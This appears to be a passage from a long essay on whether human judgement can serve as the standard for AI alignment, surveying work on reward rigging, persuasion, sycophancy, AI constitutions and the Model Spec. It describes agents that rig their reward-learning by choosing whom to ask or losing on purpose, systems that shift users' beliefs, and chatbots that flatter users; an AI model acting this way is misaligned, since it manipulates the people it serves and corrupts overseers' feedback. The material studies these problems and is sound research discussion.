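How much drift in people's criteria undermines prediction depends on why the criteria change. If grading helps people discover what they cared about all along, they should end up with much the same criteria whichever outputs they see, and a machine might learn to predict those criteria. If people are reacting to the particular outputs they see, the machine can only predict what they would think after seeing certain outputs in a certain order, and somebody has to choose the order. Researchers could test which is happening by giving different outputs to two randomly chosen groups, letting both grade until their criteria stop changing, and comparing the final criteria. Either way, criteria that people write down before seeing any outputs are a poor standard for validating a machine's predictions.

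### The limit on validation

Measuring a prediction's accuracy requires the right answer. Park and colleagues got it from the people they simulated, Lee's team from people who read the summaries, and Jain's team from careful raters. In the study by Wen and colleagues, four annotators voted on which answer was more helpful. All of these accuracy figures depended on asking people, though some researchers reused answers that people had given earlier.

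A different task in Wen's study avoids this limit because it had a separate record of the right answers. The model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written, and the bloggers had given their gender when they wrote. The model was right about 80 per cent of the time and the human annotators 60 per cent, so the researchers could tell that the model was better. According to the second step of the circularity objection, questions about what people want have no such record. If a machine and a carefully chosen panel disagree about whether an answer is helpful, the disagreement counts as the machine's mistake.

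Researchers can still use an accuracy figure of this kind to show that a machine's predictions are better than some human judgements. They can score the machine against a majority of raters instead of a single rater, or against what the woman says after reading her father's letters instead of before. Both methods use one human judgement to correct another, so they cannot show that the machine is right and people's best judgement is wrong.

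Having more models check a prediction would not show whether it matches human judgement. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how tests of language models fail, describes chains in which one model evaluates another and a third evaluates the evaluation. The models in such a chain can come to agree with each other while moving away from human judgement, for instance by favouring fluent answers over accurate ones at every stage. The survey recommends comparing AI judges with people or with an outside measure of success at the task.

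Shankar and colleagues point out that users can be sure an automatic evaluator agrees with them on every output only if they grade every output themselves, and then the evaluator saves no work. Anyone who uses one has to treat judgements about some cases as evidence about the others.

### From checked cases to unchecked ones

Factories and auditors routinely check a random sample instead of every item, and for ordinary cases the reasoning is well understood. Suppose the company that sells the letter-sorting assistant picks 300 of its decisions at random, asks the customers about them, and finds no mistakes. It can then be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. If the assistant makes a million decisions a year, it could still make nearly ten thousand mistakes, so the company would also want to know how bad they could be. Throwing away the last letter from a parent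 is worse than throwing away a catalogue somebody wanted.

The calculation works only if the unchecked decisions come from the same pool as the checked ones. If all 300 checked decisions were about letters, they don't support the same conclusion about diaries. Even a perfect record may not distinguish a good predictor from a bad one. In the diamond example, the direct translator and the human simulator agreed on every case simple enough for people to check. The online comments are a similar but real case, where a method that labels explicit comments by their toxicity will look accurate for as long as explicitness and toxicity go together.

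Trusting predictions about a new kind of case therefore requires some evidence about how the system makes them. If researchers could show that the assistant keeps letters because they mention friends and family, and not because they are handwritten, they would have a reason to expect it to do well on typed letters, even though nobody had checked those. A good record on several surprising kinds of case would also help. The evidence on twins is not encouraging, since most of their accuracy on new questions came from what the model had already learned about people in general.

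A system could instead ask for help whenever a case was unfamiliar. In the fact-checking experiment, the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, which made it possible to divide the work. But the researchers established this on the same sort of sentences, and a system may be just as confident about an unfamiliar case. Someone still has to test whether its confidence falls when it should.

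### What would show that asking is unnecessary

A company that wanted to stop asking people could test whether that was safe. It would record the system's predictions before asking anyone, so that nobody could adjust them afterwards. Some cases would come at random from ordinary use, and people outside the company would choose others to be as unlike the training cases as possible. The test would have to include plenty of cases where the system was confident, since those are the ones nobody would otherwise look at.

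To judge well, participants should see the actual letters, have time to revise their standards, and read the material in different random orders. Some of them should judge the same cases again a few weeks later. The company could then compare how often the system disagreed with people with how often people disagreed with their own earlier answers. It could also compare the system with simple methods, such as always predicting the most common answer. Where the system and a person disagreed, the person could choose between the two answers without knowing which was whose. If people regularly preferred the system's answer to their own, that would be much better evidence for replacing them than a high average score.

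The system could fail such an experiment in informative ways. It might predict most people's judgements well and a minority's badly, or predict well only until the participants had read a few of the letters. To show that people no longer need to be asked about some kind of case, the system would have to predict their judgements about as accurately as they repeat them when asked again. It would have to do so for each group of people and each reading order, without making serious mistakes more often than people do.

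Because people's wishes change, the company would also have to repeat the test later, without giving the system any new human answers. It would need about 430 cases in each round to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fall in agreement from 95 to 90 per cent. If the assistant made a million decisions a year and was tested once a year, the company would ask people about fewer than one decision in two thousand, and the woman herself might never be asked.

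## Does human judgement remain a sound standard when AI influences it?

A company tests its letter-sorting assistant once a year by comparing its answers with customers' answers. The customers' answers need to be independent of the assistant, but the customers have been using it all year. If using it has led them to count letters about beans as business, they will agree with it more often, and its score will rise because their judgement has changed.

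People's judgements can also be a poor standard for reasons unrelated to AI. Some researchers conclude that people need protection and better conditions for judging. Others would build a fixed model of what people want before any influence begins, and consult it instead of the people.

### An agent that chooses whom to ask

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. Their main example is a child who asks a parent which career to follow and accepts the first answer. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the reward for becoming a banker is 10 if the child is meant to be a banker, while the reward for becoming a doctor is 1 if the child is meant to be a doctor. If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child can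 get the higher reward by asking the mother, but learns nothing from her answer.

Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable, because the agent's actions change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't alter. In symbols, the probability of a reward function R after a history h is then

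P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where h is everything the agent has done and observed, μ is a world it might be in, and the sum covers all such worlds. The agent's actions can give it evidence about which world it is in, but they have no other effect on R. The child's process is uninfluenceable if the parents are certain to agree, since asking either of them reveals the same fact.

An agent can sometimes manipulate its goal without changing what it is rewarded for on average. Suppose it is about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding its side. Normally it earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it earns the point if its side loses. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a win by white. But it will change the rule and lose on purpose, because losing is easier.

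A riggable process can also make an agent do worse on every reward function it might learn. If the child loses a point for asking the mother, whichever career is right, the child will still ask her, because that leads to a score of 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. If the child had asked the father and otherwise taken the same actions, the score would have been one point higher on both reward functions.

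One remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent. If you tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. If you instead tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written had you never switched it on, what it writes gives no evidence of that reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid containing money, a stethoscope and two parents. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, and they counted the mother's answer as correct. The "counterfactual" agent in the table aimed at what the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her.

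| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent did | Its own estimate of its reward | Its reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, although her answer was predictable | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asked the father, who was nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

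The middle row is the most worrying because the agent avoided asking a question whose answer it could predict. As long as it asked nobody, it stayed undecided between the careers and could count half the value of the money.

This remedy makes it harder for people to go on correcting the system. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs, so designers who want to rule out rigging have to settle a great deal in advance. Assistance games avoid this problem in theory by treating what a person wants as a fact the machine cannot change, but the woman's wishes about her father's letters depended partly on which letters she read first. Without forging anything, an assistant that earned a point for each box it finished could put the love letters on top, and she would sincerely tell it to throw everything away.

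### Which self should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extended the usual mathematical model of a decision-making agent so that the person's reward function can change, partly because of what the agent does. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates being shown one at −100 before he believes them and +100 afterwards. A system that adds up the ratings Bob holds at each step loses 100 at first and gains 100 every time after that, so converting him gives a positive total from the third step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximize clicks over time have roughly this goal.

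They compared eight answers to the question of whose evaluation the system should try to satisfy.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Gives the system a reason to make people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| The person's at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
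| The one the person would have had at each moment without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their views, and can still reward influence |
| The person's at each moment, with a ban on influencing it | Often leaves the system with nothing to do |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| A version that designers choose as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
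| Every version the person could become, none of which may do worse than without the system | Often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues found that every option either risks influence people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious to be useful. They suspect there may be no single right definition of the best behaviour when a person's wishes change. They are still cautiously hopeful, because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes should count.

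Judging at the end resembles how chatbots are usually trained, with raters comparing finished answers. If flattering raters or hiding something from them can make an answer win, training will reward that. But Bob's ratings are invented numbers, so they don't show how much a real system can influence a person's judgement.

### Measurements of persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics. The researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information, and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best human persuaders.

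| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues themselves. For the coaching, 43 of them spent about eight hours using a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching brought no significant improvement.

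The AI lost its whole lead over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human speed and message length. Without that limit, it replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit. False claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. So someone who changes their mind after such a conversation may have no good way to tell whether the change was justified.

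In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. One conversation therefore seems unlikely to have a large, lasting effect on anyone's political views. But the woman will talk to her assistant many times, and the study did not test the effect of repeated conversations.

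### Moral judgements and flattery

Chatbots may be able to change people's moral views as well as their views on policy. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who works badly, on a nine-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a neutral one. When the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7, though only 26 people contributed to that comparison.

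These figures may overstate the chatbot's influence, because it argued for leniency whenever the first rating was above the middle of the scale and for strictness whenever it was below. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time anyway. Ratings of the acts discussed with the neutral chatbot stayed level, but they averaged about 5.5 to begin with, so this tendency would have had little effect on them. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Still, the study had few participants, and a larger one that picked the direction at random would be much more convincing.

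An AI system can also affect people's judgement by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one willing to disagree. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about a point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts, and telling people the advice came from an AI made no significant difference. The comparison was between two kinds of chatbot, so it doesn't show what people would have decided without advice.

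In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that users rated the sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher for quality and trusted the chatbot that gave them more.

Flattery does not always change what people do, however. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people a chance to win £97 and asked how much of it they would donate to a malaria charity. People discussed the decision with an AI, with another participant or with nobody. There were 572 participants, including the human advisers. The AI affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers, and people trusted the AI more. But average donations were £25.80 with AI advice, £28.30 with human advice and £30.40 with none, and the differences were not statistically significant.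 This is only weak evidence that AI advice has no effect at all.

When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how much to donate, its answer was the full £97 in all 20 attempts. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The researchers think the model adapted to the person it was talking to.

That helps explain how this result fits with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, whose AI was instructed to persuade. An AI that adapts to people may not change their choices, but in that case their approval of its advice is poor evidence that the advice was good, because the advice partly repeated their own opinion.

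### Unreliable judges without AI

Psychologists have long studied the kind of inconsistent answers Steiner complains about. Around 1970, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a choice between a bet with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but, when asked to name a selling price for each, put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the way they are asked helps shape it. A question about price, for example, draws attention to the size of the prize. On this account, neither answer reflects a ranking that people already had.

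In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong used a survey from 1950 to make a similar point. When asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36 per cent of Americans agreed. This rose to 73 per cent when interviewers first asked whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. Armstrong thought most people had some attachment to both a free press and their country, and the question asked first brought one of these to mind more than the other. In his view, asking which answer showed their real values was the wrong question.

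In 2018 Wei Dai, who also questioned June Ku's assumptions, argued that human judgement may fail in situations nobody has faced before, just as machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those in their training. He thought that even if nobody intended harm and an AI sincerely tried to help, it could offer people options that some part of their motivation can't resist, as games and social media already do for some. By searching for what people like most, it might in effect search for cases where their judgement fails. It could also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

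A more radical doubt concerns where human values came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example about someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that a pill designed to produce this belief caused it. The belief could still be true, but the person has lost their reason for holding it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays a role similar to the pill's, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

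Some of these arguments target particular values, such as the desire for retribution or the preference for our own species. If one of them is sound, a panel's unanimous view that animals hardly matter is weaker evidence than it looks. Dale and Saad add that such an argument might affect whose preferences a procedure should include and which procedures are fair. The most ambitious arguments target all moral values, but they leave nothing to replace human judgement. Telling an AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, still relies on a human judgement that this is the right instruction.

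Dale and Saad think evolutionary debunking arguments can count against some moral beliefs even if right and wrong depend on human attitudes. That dependence gives only partial protection, by suggesting that evolution could not have led those attitudes away from the truth. Suppose that moral facts are whatever people would settle on after careful reflection with full information, and that someone who now thinks wasting food is always wrong would drop that belief on learning how it evolved. The evidence about evolution then counts against the belief. Dale and Saad also call the standing of debunking arguments "extremely controversial", so the arguments are better treated as a reason for less confidence in some judgements than as proof that people can't judge.

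### Protecting the judge

It still makes sense to consult people even when AI influences their judgement. A doctor who finds that a patient answers differently when frightened usually waits until the patient is calm and asks again.

Some precautions follow fairly directly from the experiments. Developers could record people's judgements before the system talks to them, as Maier and colleagues did with a first, non-binding donation, and keep both answers. They could limit a system to arguing briefly and slowly for its proposals, although an AI restricted in this way was still as persuasive as a coached debater. They could include judges who do not use the system, and keep the system from choosing the questions, the order of the material or the people it asks. Waiting before taking the final verdict should also help, since much of a single conversation's effect seems to fade.

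If people construct preferences as they answer, a developer can at least help them do it well. In 1993 Slovic, Lichtenstein and Robin Gregory suggested that those who elicit people's values should work like architects, building values that hold up, rather than like archaeologists, uncovering values that already exist. This might mean asking the question in several ways, showing people where their answers conflict, and letting them decide what to do about the conflicts. For Wei Dai's problem, it might mean introducing new options slowly enough for people to learn what it is like to live with them.

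These precautions take time and money, and researchers have not tested most of them as a way of keeping an AI's human judges reliable. Somebody also has to decide which conditions are better, a difficulty that advocates of idealised judgement face too. The choice is easier here, because we can prefer a rested judge who has heard both sides without having to say what people would want after very long reflection.

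### Fixing the standard beforehand

If every later conversation can bend people's judgement, one option is to record that judgement carefully now and have the system follow the record. An assistant that flatters someone today can't change what she judged last year. Hibbard's plan to rate futures by people's present values relied on this, as did Leake's proposal to base the goal on a day that is already over. A goal that depends only on a past fact is what Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable.

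Carroll and colleagues show that it can be unsafe for an AI to learn a person's values once and keep acting on them. If a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's values while he still believes in unhealthy habits of thought, it will go on encouraging those habits, although he might have come to question them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, and he later changes his mind for some other reason, the best plan according to the values it learned is to change his mind back. Relearning his values every year may not help, since by then he may sincerely ask to stay as he is.

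The system can even have a reason to turn a person against the values it is serving. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, which matters more to him than being happy. If his assistant pushes him into poetry, he will come to hate it. By the standard of his original ambition, the assistant should still keep him writing poems.

A record of people's judgements also preserves chance influences on their answers that day, such as the order of the questions. A model of American opinion built in 1950 would have shown a large majority against communist journalists if people were asked about them first, but a large majority in favour if the order was reversed. Armstrong points out in *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* that making human values precise itself involves value judgements. For instance, people have to decide whether drunken behaviour reveals a person's true values,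 and they probably make that decision while sober.

A capable system also won't necessarily keep the values its designers gave it. Dale and Saad expect that a system that never encountered debunking arguments in training might encounter them in use and revise its values in response. Hiding the arguments from it would probably fail, because it could find them or work them out.

The most serious problem is that designers who trust the record over people who have lived with AI can dismiss any later objection as a product of the AI's influence. Some objections will deserve this, but if the record is wrong, designers who dismiss them all will lose their means of finding out.

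A fixed record makes more sense for a limited purpose that the person chose. In another of Carroll's examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. When she asks for fast food one evening, the assistant has some reason to refuse, because she made the earlier request with evenings like this in mind. If she calmly asks for fast food every morning for a month, that reason is much weaker.

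### When a change of mind is legitimate

People's values also change in ways few would want to prevent, such as when they have children, fall ill, move to another country or listen to someone they had always ignored. Teachers and therapists change people's values as part of their work. The woman changed her mind about the seed merchant's letters because she read them. An AI acting on a model of her preferences from the day before would have sent them for recycling.

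So a designer has to tell legitimate change from manipulation, and most of the simple tests fail. In *New circumstances, new values?*, Armstrong (2017) observed that most people object to brainwashing but see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone who disagrees with them. He asked what happens when such a conversation is itself brainwashing. People have been able to treat conversation as harmless partly because hardly anyone can overwhelm another person in ten minutes.

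The outcome doesn't settle whether the influence is desirable either. Carroll and colleagues found that the same influence could seem desirable when they kept the mathematics of Bob's example and changed only the story around it. Judging whether the new values are better than the old ones is also difficult. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, notes that comparing one supposedly final value with another seems to require some further standard. If that standard is one of the person's own values, the influence may have changed it too.

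Looking at how the change came about is more promising. A change is more suspect if it depended on false claims, if the person would reject it on learning how it happened, or if the adviser stood to gain from it. Researchers could also test whether people are responding to reasons or to the adviser by randomly assigning them to two equally skilled AI advisers that argue for opposite conclusions, then letting everyone hear the other side and waiting a few months. If the groups end up close together, that is some evidence that people responded to the reasons. If each group stays where its adviser left it, the adviser influenced their answers more than the reasons did. Teng's study does not settle this, because nobody in it heard both sides of the same case.

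An earlier record of what someone wanted is useful for comparison, but it shouldn't settle the question. Suppose the woman had written down what she expected to keep before her assistant opened the first box. After reading the love letters, she tells it to throw everything away. She may be right, since she now knows more about her father than when she wrote the note. But the change is a reason for her to leave the boxes for a week, and then to start with one that the assistant did not choose.

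## How much of writing and checking the standard is already automated

AI companies write standards for how their models should behave, and they use models to check large numbers of answers against those standards. Recently, models have also helped to draft the standards, compare them with public opinion and find ways of training other models to meet them. People still decide which standard a company adopts and what counts as success. But they increasingly choose among options a model has prepared, so their role has changed at least as much as it has shrunk.

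### Constitutional AI

An early example is Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues used in 2022 to train a harmless chatbot with a list of principles and comparisons made by an AI. A model first answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticised each answer by one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers before starting the comparisons.

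People wrote the principles, rated answers for helpfulness and compared the finished chatbots. They no longer rated answers for harmfulness one at a time. This saved a great deal of work but made some mistakes more serious, because a badly worded principle affects every comparison that uses it, while one misjudged answer only adds a little noise.

Anthropic published a list of such principles in 2023. According to Fortune (2026), they came from sources like the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

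### Claude's constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document addressed mainly to Claude, its AI model. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) give reasons for most of what they ask of Claude, because they would rather cultivate good judgement than impose strict rules. The title page also lists "several Claude models" as authors.

According to the acknowledgements in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who questioned idealised judgement, wrote significant parts and led the revision of the autumn 2025 draft. Claude models gave feedback on drafts and wrote the first versions of many passages. Seventeen named people outside the company commented in detail, including a priest and a bishop.

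Anthropic hopes that a model that thinks over Claude's constitution will reach a kind of reflective equilibrium, in which it endorses the values described there. The company asks current models for their views and wants to develop more formal ways of doing so. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi calls for a firmer commitment, under which Anthropic would always ask Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about any change and say so publicly if it overrode either of them.

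A model's comments on a draft can be useful whatever its values are. If it points out that two paragraphs contradict each other, a person can check by reading them. The model's approval of the draft is much weaker evidence, because the company trained it to hold values like those in the document, and it would probably approve even if they were mistaken. Its disagreement is more informative because training pushed it to agree, though a model can also disagree for bad reasons.

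Models do more of the work once the constitution is written. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, says that developers can give a constitution to a model as instructions, but that it matters more for creating and grading training data. Fortune describes Claude using its constitution to criticise and revise its own answers during training. Anthropic warns that training may not produce the behaviour the constitution describes, and promises to report any differences when it publishes its tests of each model.

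Anthropic has also looked for advice on what to test. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes its meetings with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, participants kept returning to how a mentor can help someone resist pressure to act badly. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision-making, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several of the company's own tests. They don't yet know how much of this was due to the reminder and how much to the pause. People supplied the idea, but Anthropic used tests it already had to judge whether it was an improvement.

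### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it writes mainly for people to read and debate. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company revises it. Anyone at OpenAI can comment or propose an edit, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and a group from many departments approves the final version. The company also collects criticism from the public. The description mentions only people as contributors.

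OpenAI argues against leaving the standard's content to the models. "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make", it writes, so a model that gets better at mathematics does not necessarily learn how to balance honesty against kindness. People would also have nothing specific to object to if the only instruction were to be helpful and safe. This second point is more about people's right to decide than the accuracy of the result, and it would hold even if the models chose well.

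OpenAI tests its models on scenarios that cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. The tests show where a model's behaviour differs from the text, and help staff see whether models interpret it as intended. When the two differ, OpenAI sometimes changes the Model Spec instead of retraining the model. It also aims to describe behaviour no more than about three months ahead of what the models do. There are good practical reasons for this, since a rule may turn out to be a bad one when a model follows it, but a model's score can then rise because the standard has moved towards the model.

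| | Constitutional AI (2022) | Claude's constitution (2026) | Model Spec (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Researchers | Anthropic staff, with some first drafts by Claude models | OpenAI staff |
| Who suggests changes | Researchers | Staff, outside readers and Claude models | Staff and the public |
| Do models comment on drafts? | No | Yes | Not in OpenAI's account |
| Who judges the result | People comparing answers | Anthropic, using tests that it chooses | OpenAI, using scenario tests among others |

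### Different readings of the same words

Rules do not settle how they should be applied, and companies that use models to apply a written standard have found this to be a practical problem. To address it, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* turns canons, the rules judges use to interpret unclear laws, into instructions for a model. These tell the model to assume, for example, that a word has the same meaning throughout a text, that every word adds something, and that a specific instruction overrides a general one.

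Suppose the woman tells her assistant to discard business letters but keep everything from the seed merchant. Under the last of these canons, the assistant should keep the merchant's letters about bean orders, even though they are business letters. The canon is less help with an old business letter from a friend if she has said to keep letters from friends and discard business letters more than ten years old, because it isn't clear which instruction is more specific. Lawyers have the same trouble. Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar, showed in 1950 that many canons have an opposite that a judge could cite just as well. Canons can make models more consistent, but somebody has to choose the canons and decide which take priority when they conflict.

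OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Model Spec with public opinion, using a model to rank possible answers by how well they followed the document. The researchers found that the rankings could depend on which underlying model they used. The Model Spec says that a model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, and the researchers noted that different interpretations of this sentence could produce different rankings. The ranking model had also been trained on human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the text.

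The people who wrote the Model Spec know what they meant, so they could correct these interpretations. But the project needed hundreds of thousands of rankings, far more than they could read. They gave their views only on the final proposals.

### Asking the public

Most of the people who write these documents work for the companies that publish them. Scientific American reports that there is no agreed method for choosing a chatbot's values and that outsiders had little input until recently.

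In 2024, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried a method called Moral Graph Elicitation with a representative sample of 500 Americans. A language model interviewed participants about how a chatbot should respond to three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. It asked what they thought mattered in that situation and summarised the answer as a value. Participants then compared values and judged whether someone who moved from one to another would have become wiser. Their judgements formed a graph, in which the values that many people considered wiser ranked highest.

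About 89 per cent of the participants felt that the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value did not rank highest. That is a good result for such divisive questions. But a language model had summarized each person's view, and people may accept a summary that flatters them. Asking them again a few weeks later, with a summary written by somebody else, would have been a harder test.

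OpenAI's 2025 study was larger and gave models more to do. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. For each request, they ranked four model-written answers without reading the Model Spec and explained their choices. The ranking model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

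The researchers then tried two ways of using the disagreements to revise the document. In the automated one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and used the ranking model to test whether that wording would bring the document closer to what people had chosen. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them.

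The researcher noticed things the automated version missed. In one conversation, the researcher, unlike the model, inferred that the participants would want a chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. If there were many more participants, only the automated version could read everything, but it relies on one model's interpretation of the document both to find a disagreement and to test the solution.

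OpenAI staff adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected a few on principle or because they were impractical. Nobody asked the participants whether the final wording expressed what they had meant. The researchers, who were trying to automate the process, acknowledged this. They raised the circularity objection themselves, writing that finding out for certain would require going back to people to ask about both the change and its effects.

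*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used more data from the same participants. After ranking the answers, each person had rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could add their own. Language models removed unusable entries, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. To shorten the list for each request, a model merged similar criteria and chose up to four highly rated ones that did not conflict, and people reviewed the results.

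The merging can lose important information. One request came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. On average, participants favoured a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that did not scold the manager. The shorter list contains neither. Its instructions are to warn of the legal risks, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and avoid encouraging job advertisements for men only. These are sensible, but a reader would not learn from them that people had disagreed about whether to condemn the manager.

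The scoring of the full list also favours criteria that the researchers supplied. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people rate a ready-made criterion at 8, its weight is 16. If one person writes a new criterion and rates it at 8, its weight is only 8, because nobody else saw it. Giving more weight to criteria that more people have considered is reasonable, but it puts ideas that nobody had anticipated at a disadvantage.

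Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the requests, with 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have been right half the time. The scores ordered about three quarters of the pairs the same way as the whole group's average ranking. So the criteria contain some information about what people want, but much more about the group than about any one person, as with the digital twins.

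### Research that experiments can check

Some developers also hope to automate alignment research, including the invention of better ways to train and test models. In a 2025 essay on whether this could be done safely, Carlsmith distinguished research that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods, such as mathematical proof, from what he called conceptual research, where neither helps much. The distinction depends on how people can check the work, not on how much thinking it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance in the ordinary sense, but it does not count as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because physicists could test its predictions.

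He expected AI systems to be easier to trust with the first kind. People have a fairly good record of evaluating work in physics or biology, and a worse one in philosophy and in predicting the distant future. He was cautiously optimistic that building an AI that matches the best human experts at alignment research would not require major advances of the second kind.

A commenter doubted that the two can be separated so easily. He had wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, and found one measurement of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both figures, but he thought one of them rested on a mistaken assumption about what it measured. Carlsmith restated this as the possibility that a chemical clears from the gap between cells before the cells have reabsorbed it, and answered that once somebody suggests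 this explanation, another experiment can probably test it. The commenter replied that the difficulty comes before anyone suggests it, because you can't check an AI's claim that nothing is missing the way you can usually check a missing idea it finds.

Benchmarks have the same weakness. A developer can repeatedly measure how often a model flatters its users in a test, but the results won't show whether the test leaves out the most harmful kind of flattery.

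Wei Dai commented on the same essay that developers can judge work on making AI more capable by outside measures, such as revenue from AI and eventually the world's production of chips and electricity. He wrote that alignment can be evaluated only by "potentially faulty human judgement". Developers can also recover from most failures to make a system more capable and try again, but they may not be able to after an alignment failure. He concluded that alignment research might be inherently harder to automate.

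The contrast is a little less sharp than he made it. Revenue also depends on what people choose to buy, though nobody has to decide whether the money is real. And companies learn something about their models' values without asking anyone to judge them, for instance when a chatbot's advice leads to an injury. People still had to decide that injuries matter, but the number of injuries does not depend on what raters think.

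### Anthropic's automated researchers

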